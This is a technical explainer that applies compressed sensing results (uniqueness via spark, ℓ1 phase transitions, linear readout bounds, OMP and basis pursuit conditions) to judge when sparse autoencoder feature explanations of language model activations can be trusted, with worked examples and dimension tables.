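# Recovery guarantees from compressed sensing and what they imply for trusting sparse feature explanations

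## The recovery problem behind sparse feature explanations

A large language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*, x, with d entries, where d is usually a few thousand. Single entries rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, describe activations in terms of *features*. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network supposedly represents as a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations.

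A sparse feature explanation of one activation is a short list of features with strengths. Suppose it reads "French 4.1, legal vocabulary 2.3, negation 0.8". Under the words lies a claim in arithmetic: take 4.1 times the French direction, 2.3 times the legal one and 0.8 times the negation one, add them, and the sum is close to x. For a whole catalogue of n candidate directions, the claim is

x = Dz + e.

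The *dictionary* D has n columns, called *atoms*, each a unit vector. The *sparse code* z holds n strengths, of which all but k are zero, and the positions of those k form its *support*. The *noise* e is whatever the atoms don't account for. In the last step, a person or another language model looks through the inputs on which an atom has a large strength and describes what they share. This can be done for almost any atom, right or wrong, so a fluent label is weak evidence that the computation found the right atoms.

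### Why there are more features than dimensions

The assumption that features add up has some direct support. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third, although the network is highly nonlinear. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result.

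The idea that n should exceed d is separate, and its standard demonstration comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then rebuild them through a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When every feature was active all the time, the network gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that cannot all be perpendicular, is called *superposition*. It causes interference, meaning that a reading taken along one direction also picks up part of every active feature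 whose direction overlaps with it. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so interference does little harm when activity is sparse.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to full-size models. Finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things does not settle the question, because superposition is a claim about feature directions and whether they can be read back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions 45° away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost.

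If the claim is right, the equation x = Dz alone still cannot determine z when n is larger than d, whatever the data, because it gives only d equations for n unknowns. Some nonzero vector h then satisfies Dh = 0, and adding any multiple of h to z leaves the activation x unchanged. With d = 4,096 and n = 65,536, z can vary in at least 61,440 linearly independent directions without changing x.

### One activation, several explanations

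The smallest instructive case has three unit-length atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃ in a plane, at 120° to one another. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths does not change the activation. The last column of the table shows the simplest way to read the features back, which is to take the inner product of the activation with each atom and apply a ReLU.

| True code | Activation | Another code for the same activation | ReLU readout |
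|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | a₁ | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ | (0, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (3, 1, 0) | 3a₁ + a₂ | (2, 0, −1) | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show a case where recovery succeeds and one where it is impossible. The readout is exact when only one feature is active, whatever its strength. When all three are equally active, the activation is zero, just as it is when none are active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

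The middle rows follow from the same arithmetic. For (1, 1, 0), the sparsest code is a single feature with strength −1, which is the wrong answer. If negative strengths are ruled out, the true code is again the sparsest. The readout finds the right support but halves both strengths. For (3, 1, 0), the readout loses a₂ altogether because the interference from a₁ outweighs it. This loss comes from the readout, since the activation still determines the answer. (3, 1, 0) is the only non-negative code with two or fewer active features that produces that activation.

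### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding D and z in a real network is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on millions of activations collected from the large one. Its encoder computes a code in one pass, and its decoder adds up atoms:

z = σ(W x + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts the matrix W, the dictionary D and the offsets b and c. The function σ makes the code sparse. In the original design it is a ReLU, and training minimises a loss with two parts,

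‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

a reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, one of the 2026 papers in this line, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still describes training as this pairing of reconstruction and sparsity.

Shi and colleagues describe how training can lower the penalty by shrinking every strength a little and accepting a worse reconstruction, so the strengths come out too small even where the support is right. The TopK design avoids this by keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this design with no penalty term. The drawback is that k is the same for every input, regardless of how many features the input contains.

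Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace SAEs to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which fitted the same kind of model to images and other signals. The terminology can confuse readers who move between the literatures. The step from x to z is the *encoder* of an SAE, but it is called the *decoder* in recovery theory because it undoes the compression.

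### What compressed sensing established

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies the equation x = Dz when z is sparse. It took shape between 2004 and 2006, originally to let scanners and cameras collect fewer measurements. In that setting, x contains the measurements and z is the unknown signal.

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, began with a puzzling experiment on a standard test image from medical imaging. They kept only the image's frequency content along 22 radial lines, almost 50 times below the sampling rate the classical rule requires. The usual method, which sets the missing frequencies to zero, gave an image full of artefacts. When they instead chose the image with the least total variation (roughly, the sum of its jumps in brightness) among all those that matched the data, they recovered the original exactly.

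If two different sparse codes produced the same measurements, their difference would be a fairly sparse vector that D sends to zero. For a suitable D no such vector exists, so the sparse code is unique. To find it, a direct search would have to try every possible support, and there are about 10¹⁷⁶ of them when 50 of 65,536 atoms are active. It is much easier to find the code with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, ‖z‖₁, among all those that fit the measurements. Candes and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently sparse signals and the overwhelming majority of frequency choices, this code is also the sparsest one.

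*Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) extended the method to random measurements and to signals whose strengths tail off gradually. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) added the noise term e and showed that, under a condition on the matrix, the error in the recovered signal is at most a constant times the size of the noise. *Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006) showed that matrices with randomly drawn columns work almost as well as any that one could design.

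All of this depends on the matrix, and a large number of measurements does not make up for a bad one. The 2004 paper gives a counterexample in which a sparse signal of 10,000 entries has a spike at every hundredth position. If we measure 9,900 of its 10,000 frequencies, leaving out only the multiples of 100, every measurement is zero, and the spikes vanish just as the three equal features in the plane did.

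### A known matrix and a learned one

*An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (Candes and Wakin, 2008) bases the theory on two principles: sparsity, a property of the signal, and incoherence, a property of how the signal is measured. An engineer who builds a scanner controls the incoherence. Donoho wrote explicitly of designing the measurements. Candes and Tao noted that their recovery algorithm requires knowledge of the basis in which the signal is sparse, though not of the spikes' locations or heights.

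An interpretability researcher neither designs the feature directions nor has a list of them. They come from the network's training, which does not optimize them to be invertible. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* classes the step from activation to code as a compressed sensing problem, which is fair, but the SAE must first learn its dictionary from the same kind of data that it then explains. The researcher also can't check the result against the truth, as an engineer can by photographing a known object. Klindt and colleagues, who build their whole programme on compressed sensing, never observe the true variables, so they use measures of interpretability as a proxy.

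A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be wrong. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two true features always occur together, no objective that rewards only reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths are also proportional, a single atom pointing along their combined direction reconstructs every activation perfectly. The sparsity term then favours this wrong solution because it uses fewer active atoms than the correct dictionary.

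### Support, strengths and dictionary

"Recovery" can therefore mean several things, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the others. Recovering the *support* means finding which features are active on an input, which is enough to tell whether a model represented "this is a test" at a given moment. Recovering the *strengths* means also finding how active each feature is, which matters for comparing inputs or ranking features by importance. Once D and the support are known, the strengths are comparatively easy to find. Candes and colleagues observe in the 2005 paper that if an oracle revealed the support, the problem would reduce to ordinary least squares. Recovering the *dictionary* means finding the atoms, up to their order and sign. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate claim from reading feature values accurately, and note that the values can be readable even when the data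 do not determine the dictionary.

Errors come at two levels as well.

| | In the dictionary | On a single input |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | An atom matches no true feature | The code marks an atom active although its feature is absent |
| Missing feature | A true feature has no atom | A feature is present but the code leaves it out |

Even with a perfect dictionary, the code for a single input can be wrong. In the plane example, it missed a₂ although all three atoms were correct. Errors in the dictionary tend to cause the opposite kind of error on inputs. Suppose a true feature has no atom, and its direction lies midway between two atoms that are 60° apart. When that feature alone is active with strength 1, the code can reconstruct the activation with zero error by giving each neighbouring atom a strength of about 0.58. The explanation then consists of two spurious features and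 omits the only real one.

### What "true feature" can mean

These definitions depend on the word "true", and researchers have not agreed on what it means. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand. They provisionally settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular. In practice, researchers use three standards.

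One view takes a true feature to be a cause in an assumed data-generating process. Hidden variables, such as the presence of an elephant, produce the data, and recovery means inferring those variables from the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies this view as the starting point of causal representation learning, the field that studies when hidden causes can be recovered from observations. Klindt and colleagues adopt it but concede that it is somewhat controversial, similar to assuming a Platonic reality behind the data.

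Under another standard, a feature is true if the network's computation depends on it, which researchers test by changing the feature inside the network and watching the output. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, meaning patterns that help describe their statistics, instead of features of the model. The survey by Shi and colleagues gives an example of this difference. An ordinary SAE used 593 atoms for a cluster around one direction along which activations varied greatly. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, and an SAE also trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two atoms for it.

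The remaining standard is reproducibility, by which a feature counts if it returns when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that return carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But true features can also be unstable. In the paper's synthetic data, where the true features were known, some occupied a small subspace instead of a single line, and every run found the subspace but placed its atoms differently inside it. Reproducibility also doesn't prove that a feature is true, since an atom that merges two features that always occur together could return in every run.

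Recovery theorems address only the first standard, causes in an assumed process. They assume that some D and z generated x, and guarantee that a method returns z, or D, if certain conditions hold. They do not establish whether the network uses what the method returns, which is an empirical question. If the data admit only one dictionary and training reaches it, separate runs must agree. Disagreement between runs is therefore a sign that a condition failed or that training fell short, but agreement does not show that the conditions held and training succeeded.

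The conditions are best checked in order, because a later one is of little use if an earlier one fails. The first is whether d dimensions can carry k active features out of n in a recoverable form. The second is whether the particular dictionary permits recovery, both in the worst case and for the features that actually fire together. The third concerns the inference method and its rule for when to stop adding features, and the fourth is whether training found the right dictionary. The remaining questions are how far the data alone can expose spurious and missing features, and what happens to the whole scheme when activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

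## Checking whether recovery is possible at these dimensions

The first check needs only the activation width d, the dictionary size n and the number of active features k. An activation can have a unique k-sparse code once d reaches 2k. Finding that code without an exhaustive search takes several times as many dimensions, and reading it out with a single linear map can take far more still.

### When a sparse code is unique

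The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The three atoms at 120° in a plane have spark 3, because they sum to zero and any two are independent. A dictionary that contains the same atom twice has spark 2, however large d is.

An activation determines its code uniquely among codes with at most k active features (k-sparse codes) exactly when spark(D) > 2k. Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent and the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, if the spark is at most 2k, some nonzero vector h with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Dh = 0. Those entries can be split into two groups of at most k. Let z contain one group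 and let z′ contain the other with its signs reversed. Then z − z′ = h, so Dz = Dz′, and two different k-sparse codes share an activation.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most d + 1. Uniqueness therefore requires d ≥ 2k.

The condition for uniqueness is weaker if strengths cannot be negative. A nonzero vector h = z − z′ with Dh = 0 then breaks uniqueness only if it has at most k positive and at most k negative entries, because z must be nonzero wherever h is positive, and z′ wherever h is negative. In the plane example, h is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so all three entries have the same sign. Non-negative codes with two active features are therefore unique there, although signed ones are not.

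Random dictionaries do as well on this test as any dictionary can. *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) notes that 2k + 1 random measurements are enough to determine a k-sparse vector, because randomly drawn columns are almost surely in general position. It also calls recovering that vector "daunting", because in general this takes an exhaustive search. By this standard, an activation vector of 2,304 numbers could carry more than a thousand active features, but the search needed to identify them would be too large to run.

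The spark of a large learned dictionary is typically intractable to compute (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*), so theorems tend to assume the condition. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) considers a network trained to predict labels that depend on sparse hidden variables only through a compressed linear measurement. If the measurement matrix has spark above 2k and the network is wide enough, then at the training optimum, the map from the hidden variables to the part of the activation that the classifier uses sends exactly the same vectors to zero as the measurement matrix does. It therefore has the same spark, and each activation still determines its hidden variables. The theorem assumes the spark condition for the data's measurement matrix, which still has to be justified separately.

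Spark also doesn't account for noise. Two atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, so they don't lower the spark, but a small change in the activation is enough to make recovery pick the wrong one.

### What it takes to find the code

There are roughly (2.72·n/k)ᵏ ways to choose k active atoms out of n, and the logarithm of that number is about k·ln(n/k) + k. Real activations have finite precision, which limits how many of these choices they can represent. Shi and colleagues give the limit as (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ distinguishable messages when each of the d entries lies between −R and R and can be resolved to within r. Each choice of atoms needs its own message, so at a given precision d must grow at least in proportion to k·ln(n/k), whatever the method. Identifying one of the 10¹⁷⁶ possible supports for 50 active atoms out of 65,536 takes about 585 bits.

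Minimising ‖z‖₁ achieves the same growth as the counting argument gives. With a random dictionary, it needs only C·k·ln(n/k) dimensions, where C is a modest constant. Since n appears only inside the logarithm, the requirement grows slowly with dictionary size. With C = 2, doubling n adds about 1.4·k dimensions, while doubling k nearly doubles the requirement.

This would let a layer hold exponentially many features, but only if k stays fixed as n grows, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If every feature is active with a fixed probability, k grows along with n, and the number of features can only grow in proportion to d. If each feature is active on one input in a thousand and C = 2, the ceiling is about 72 features per dimension.

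The constant comes from a *phase transition*. With a large random dictionary, ℓ1 minimisation recovers nearly all codes up to some value of k, but fails on most of them when k is slightly larger. The change becomes more abrupt as the dimensions grow.

Donoho and Tanner used geometry to locate the transition. The codes with ‖z‖₁ ≤ 1 form a polytope, a many-sided solid with a corner at plus and minus one unit of each feature. A sparse code lies on one of its low-dimensional faces. Multiplying by D flattens the solid into d dimensions, where some faces stay on the surface and others end up inside. The points on an inside face have another code with a smaller ‖z‖₁, and the minimisation returns that code instead.

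In the plane example, D flattens an octahedron into a hexagon. All six corners of the octahedron remain corners of the hexagon, so ℓ1 minimisation recovers every single-feature code. Of the twelve edges, only the six that join features of opposite sign stay on the boundary. The edge between a₁ and a₂ falls inside the hexagon, beneath the corner −a₃, which is why ℓ1 minimisation returns (0, 0, −1) instead of (1, 1, 0). With non-negative codes, the relevant shape is the triangle a₁a₂a₃. All three of its edges stay on the boundary, so every pair of features is recoverable.

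Donoho and Tanner distinguish two thresholds. When d is much smaller than n, a typical support with typical signs is recoverable if

d > 2k·ln(n/d),

which they call the weak threshold. The strong threshold, which covers every support and every sign pattern at once, is about

d > 2e·k·ln(n/(d√π)),

where e here is the number 2.718. The guarantee for all supports thus costs nearly three times as many dimensions, apart from the change inside the logarithm.

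Requiring non-negative strengths raises both thresholds. For d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, the limit for typical supports in their results is about 385 active features if signs are free and 558 if strengths cannot be negative. For all supports, the limits are 89 and 133. The advantage shrinks as n/d grows, and when d is a tiny fraction of n, the two limits for typical supports are the same to leading order. SAE codes are non-negative, but this helps less for a dictionary with dozens of atoms per dimension than for one with two.

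The original proofs used Gaussian matrices. Simulations suggested that other random matrices behave the same way, and *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) gave the first rigorous proof for a broad class of them, but it doesn't cover matrices that aren't random.

### Reading features out with one linear map

ℓ1 minimisation solves a new problem for each activation. A probe, or one row of an SAE's encoder, instead takes an inner product with a fixed direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out what this restriction costs. They required one linear map to read every strength to within ε, for every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1. They found that d must grow at least as fast as

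(k²/ln k)·ln(n/k),

and that k²·ln n is enough, up to constants that depend on ε.

The sufficient condition comes from bounding the readout error. When the readout uses the atoms themselves as its directions, the error on one feature is the sum of its overlaps with the other active features, each multiplied by that feature's strength. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features together contribute an error of less than ε. Random atoms have overlaps this small once d is about 4k²·ln n/ε².

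The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout directions may differ from the atoms. Garg and colleagues put all the inner products between readout directions and atoms into an n × n matrix. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal is close to 1 because each feature must register on its own readout. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal cannot have only tiny entries elsewhere. Applying the theorem to every large subset of features shows that each contains an interfering pair. By a counting argument from graph theory, some feature then has at least 2k others that each disturb its readout by more than ε/k. At least k of those others disturb it in the same direction, so an input that activates exactly k of these features pushes the readout off by more than ε.

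Garg and colleagues prove the same growth for on/off features read through a bias and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU. If the output is positive only when the feature is on, the underlying linear score must already be higher when the feature is on than when it is off, so a threshold on that score would separate the two cases without the activation function. This result covers the encoder of a ReLU SAE. It does not cover a TopK encoder, which also starts from linear scores but uses a cut-off that changes with each input.

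An SAE's encoder and decoder often use different directions for the same feature, but this mismatch doesn't prove that the SAE has failed. Accurate readout requires each readout direction to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' atoms. It doesn't have to point along its own feature's atom, and Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare nonlinear and linear recovery for a million features, 100 of them active. With the unknown constants set to 1, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 is then enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery. However, the lower bound for approximate strengths holds only under a condition on the tolerance ε, which at these values would have to exceed 2.2. Such a tolerance is useless because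 strengths never exceed 1. The 20,000 is therefore best read as an indication of how the formula scales, since nobody has proved that it is the minimum for this case.

The quadratic cost comes from insisting on the worst case, in which all k disturbances push the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaced this with a requirement about probability. Fix a support, then draw the atoms independently and uniformly from all directions. The disturbances now have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their sum is typically about √(k/d) for strengths of size 1. Without noise, every strength comes out within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

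d ≥ 2k·ln(2n/δ)/ε².

The requirement again depends linearly on k, and noise raises it by using up part of the tolerance. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, at most 24 of them active, failure rates came close to a Gaussian estimate as decoding became reliable.

The next table compares the results for the same million features with 100 active. The figures 920 and 20,000 are published, and the rest come from substituting directly into the formulas. Telling a feature of strength 1 from an absent one requires a tolerance of ½.

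| Recovery method and requirement | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation, constant set to 1 | 920 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, constant set to 2 | 1,840 |
| Linear, fixed support, ε = ½, 99% probability | 15,300 (sufficient) |
| Linear, every support, lower-bound formula with constant 1 | 20,000 |
| Linear, every support, ε = ½, random atoms | 2.2 million (sufficient) |

The relaxed guarantee removes the square but still requires nearly four times the width of a 4,096-dimensional model, so the better exponent alone is not enough to guarantee linear readout at this k. The result also assumes that the support is independent of the directions, but training may well place features that often occur together in related directions. Vompa accepts that the link to the workings of language models remains speculative.

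Average accuracy over inputs is a separate target. Shi and colleagues store two on/off features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If each is active 1% of the time, a ReLU readout explains about 99% of the variance of each, because it errs only when both are active. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are, so a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

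### Applying the rule of thumb

For a quick check, a reasonable rule is

d ≥ 2k·ln(n/k).

The constant 2 matches the transition that Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed when they solved for each code using the true dictionary. The rule is somewhat stricter than Donoho and Tanner's weak threshold because k is smaller than d, which makes the logarithm larger. The margin is welcome because Donoho and Tanner's thresholds assume activations without noise. *Living on the edge* (2013) attributes bounds for stable recovery to separate work by Xu and Hassibi.

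Noise can change the result of this check considerably. *The Price of Sparsity* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2025) summarises what is known about finding the support when the matrix is random and dense and the noise is Gaussian. If d is too small, no method can recover any fixed fraction of the support. At intermediate d, an exhaustive search succeeds, but researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can. When d exceeds 2k·ln(n − k), the LASSO finds the support quickly. The LASSO minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on ‖z‖₁, which is the original SAE loss with the dictionary held fixed.

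The next table applies all three formulas to the values of d, n and k in five configurations. These calculations are not published findings. The verdict is based on the rule of thumb. Gemma-2-2B is an open language model from Google.

| Configuration | d | n | k | Weak threshold, 2k·ln(n/d) | Rule of thumb, 2k·ln(n/k) | Verdict | LASSO with noise, 2k·ln(n − k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 130 | 370 | passes | 660 |
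| Narrower model | 512 | 4,096 | 64 | 270 | 532 | borderline | 1,060 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 1,110 | 1,960 | passes | 3,590 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 320 | 2,220 | 3,480 | fails | 7,170 |
| Synthetic test | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 140 | 203 | fails | 320 |

Only the first configuration meets all three requirements, and only the synthetic test misses all three. With 320 active features, Gemma-2-2B barely meets the weak threshold, so a random dictionary of that size would still permit recovery of typical supports from noise-free activations. With 160, it comfortably passes the rule of thumb, but the strong threshold would require more than 2,500 dimensions, so ℓ1 minimisation would fail to recover some supports even without noise. The LASSO guarantee of exact support recovery under noise does not apply at either setting.

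The failures in this table apply only to efficient methods. By Chaabouni and Gamarnik's formulas, recovery by any method is impossible below roughly 2k·ln(n/k)/ln k dimensions when noise is low. For Gemma-2-2B with 320 active features, that limit is about 600 dimensions, far fewer than the model has. The activation may well contain enough information to determine which features are active, but there is no known way to extract it in a reasonable time.

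### The tool's n and k

The two Gemma rows describe the same activations using different SAEs, and their verdicts differ. The k in the formula should be the number of features active in the network, but the available k is the number the SAE was set to report or happened to produce. Lowering it from 320 to 160 changes the verdict to a pass without changing the network. If the network has 320 active features, the shorter explanation omits at least half of them.

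The same goes for n. With d = 2,304 and 73,728 features, the rule of thumb allows about 194 to be active. If the network had ten times as many features as the SAE has atoms, the limit would fall only to about 134. Errors in k matter more because the required number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to k. A reported L0 is also usually an average, so inputs with unusually many active features can exceed the limit even when the average does not.

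The rule is therefore more useful in reverse, for estimating how many active features the width can support. For Gemma-2-2B, that number is below 200 for a wide range of n. One can then ask whether it is plausible that the model represents fewer properties than that at a single token, but this can't be determined from d, n or k.

Learned dictionaries aren't random either, which can make recovery harder or easier. Training may produce near-duplicate atoms, or groups of atoms that almost cancel, and recovery then fails at dimensions where a random dictionary would succeed. Spreading the atoms evenly doesn't prevent this, as the three in the plane show. But a network may also arrange its features so that the combinations that occur are easy to separate, even with too few dimensions to separate arbitrary ones. Shi and colleagues stress that randomness is one way to obtain the property that recovery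 needs, and that applying a guarantee to a trained network requires checking that property on the dictionary itself.

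## Worst-case guarantees: coherence, exact recovery and restricted isometry

Two dictionaries with the same d and n can differ in whether they permit recovery, so we next need to check the atoms themselves. Several known conditions on D guarantee that a given algorithm returns the right code, whatever the strengths. Most of these conditions cover every support of size k at once, so they give strong guarantees but are very hard for a large learned dictionary to meet.

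### Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit

A *pursuit* solves for the code of each activation separately. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the support one atom at a time:

1. Start with an empty support and set the residual r equal to x.
2. Take the inner product of r with every atom, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the support.
3. Refit the strengths of all the chosen atoms together by least squares.
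4. Set r to the part of x that the new fit leaves over. Return to step 2 until the support has k atoms or another stopping rule applies.

The refit leaves r orthogonal to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice. It also never removes an atom, so a wrong choice stays in the support, although a later refit may reduce its strength to zero.

*Basis pursuit* is the signal-processing name for ℓ1 minimisation. To compute it, write z as p − q, where p and q have no negative entries, and minimise the sum of all their entries subject to D(p − q) = x. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle. With noise, the constraint becomes ‖x − Dz‖ ≤ η for some tolerance η. If strengths cannot be negative, q is not needed.

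*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) compares OMP, which is simple and fast, with basis pursuit, which takes much more computation but appeared more powerful in experiments.

### Five atoms that mislead both methods

Suppose a dictionary in four dimensions contains the standard unit vectors e₁ to e₄ and a fifth unit-length atom, g = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), and the true activation is x = e₁ + e₂. Any four of the five atoms are linearly independent, so the spark is 5 and every code with two active features is unique. The dictionary therefore passes the test in the previous section.

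OMP nevertheless picks g first, because g's inner product with x is 1.4, while those of e₁ and e₂ are both 1. It then continues as follows (e₃ and e₄ tie in the second step, so their order is arbitrary).

| Step | Atom added | Strengths after the refit | Energy of x explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | g 1.40 | 98% |
| 2 | e₃ | g 1.41, e₃ −0.14 | 99% |
| 3 | e₄ | g 1.43, e₃ −0.14, e₄ −0.14 | 100% |

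After three steps, the reconstruction is perfect, but all three reported features are spurious and both real ones are missing. Basis pursuit returns the same code because the absolute values of that code's strengths sum to 1.71, which is less than the true code's sum of 2.

Basis pursuit recovers the true code here if strengths must be non-negative. Any code that uses g has to cancel the small components of g along e₃ and e₄, which takes negative strengths, so e₁ + e₂ is the only non-negative code that fits exactly. This no longer works if the fit can be approximate. With a tolerance of 0.2, about 14% of the length of x, g alone at strength 1.4 is acceptable again, and its total strength is lower than that of the true code.

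If OMP is restricted to positive inner products, it still picks g first, then e₁, then e₂, and the third refit sets the strength of g to zero. If it stops after two steps, it returns g and e₁, which together explain 98% of the energy. Whether this method gives the right answer therefore depends on its stopping rule, even without noise.

Other activations built from the same two features give different results with the original, signed methods:

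| Activation | OMP | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ + e₂ | wrong | wrong |
| 3e₁ + e₂ | right | wrong |
| e₁ − e₂ | right | right |

In the second row, the activation's inner product is 3 with e₁ and 2.8 with g, so OMP selects e₁ first and then e₂. Basis pursuit still selects a code with g, whose ℓ₁ norm is 3.71, compared with 4 for the correct code. For a given support, whether basis pursuit succeeds depends on the signs of the strengths, not their sizes. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) also found this dependence on signs in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, and proved that some dictionaries contain supports that OMP never recovers.

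Basis pursuit can also succeed where OMP fails. If g is replaced with g′ = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and x is again e₁ + e₂, OMP picks g′, whose inner product with x is 1.2. Basis pursuit gets the right answer, because each unit of g′ removes 1.2 from the ℓ₁ norm by reducing the coefficients on e₁ and e₂, but adds 1.6 through its own coefficient and the corrections along e₃ and e₄. Agreement between the two methods is therefore some evidence for a code, but they can also agree on a wrong one, as in the first row of the table.

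### The exact recovery condition

The figure of 1.4 for g is an instance of a general quantity. Let S be the true support, D_S the matrix of its atoms and D_S⁺ the pseudo-inverse of that matrix. For an atom d_j outside S, the vector D_S⁺d_j contains the strengths with which the true atoms best imitate d_j. Tropp's *exact recovery condition* is

max over j outside S of ‖D_S⁺d_j‖₁ < 1.

When it holds, both OMP and basis pursuit recover every code on S, whatever the strengths and signs.

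For OMP, suppose that all choices so far have been correct. The residual r is then a combination of the atoms in S, and a wrong atom's inner product with it is

d_jᵀr = (D_S⁺d_j)ᵀ(D_Sᵀr).

The inner product between the residual r and a wrong atom d_j has absolute value at most ‖D_S⁺d_j‖₁ times the largest absolute inner product between r and a true atom. If that factor is below 1 for every wrong atom, OMP selects a true atom at each step and finishes in k steps.

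For basis pursuit, any other code z′ that reproduces x satisfies Dz′ = x. Multiplying both sides by D_S⁺ gives the true strengths on the right and, on the left, a sum of the vectors D_S⁺d_j weighted by the entries of z′. These vectors have an ℓ1 norm of 1 for atoms inside S and less than 1 for atoms outside it. Since z′ must use at least one atom outside S, its ℓ1 norm is larger than that of the true code.

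Tropp also proved a partial converse for OMP. If k-sparse codes are unique but the condition fails on S, OMP chooses a wrong atom at the first step for some activation built from the atoms in S. In the five-atom dictionary, e₁ + e₂ is such an activation. This converse does not hold for basis pursuit in general. With g′, for example, the condition's value is 1.2, but basis pursuit still succeeds.

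Checking the condition for a known support takes only one small least-squares fit for each remaining atom. But the researcher does not know the support in advance, so they can either check the supports that an SAE reports or look for a bound that covers all supports at once.

### The nullspace property

Basis pursuit has an exact condition of its own. A dictionary has the *nullspace property* of order k if, for every nonzero h with Dh = 0 and every set S of k atoms, the entries of h on S have a smaller absolute sum than the entries elsewhere:

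‖h_S‖₁ < ‖h_rest‖₁.

This property is equivalent to basis pursuit recovering every k-sparse code. If z has support S, any other code for the same activation is z + h for some such h. Moving from z to z + h lowers the ℓ₁ norm by at most ‖h_S‖₁ on the support and raises it by ‖h_rest‖₁ outside it, so under the property the total always rises. Conversely, suppose the inequality fails for some h and S. Then h_S is a k-sparse code, and −h_rest produces the same activation with an ℓ₁ norm no larger than that of h_S. Basis pursuit is therefore not guaranteed to return h_S.

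In the five-atom dictionary, every h is a multiple of (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, −1), with the entry for g last. The absolute values of the entries for e₁ and e₂ sum to 1.4, and those of the other three sum to 1.2, so the inequality fails for S = {e₁, e₂}. It also fails when S contains g together with e₁ or e₂. The other seven pairs and each feature on its own satisfy it, so they are safe whatever the signs of their coefficients.

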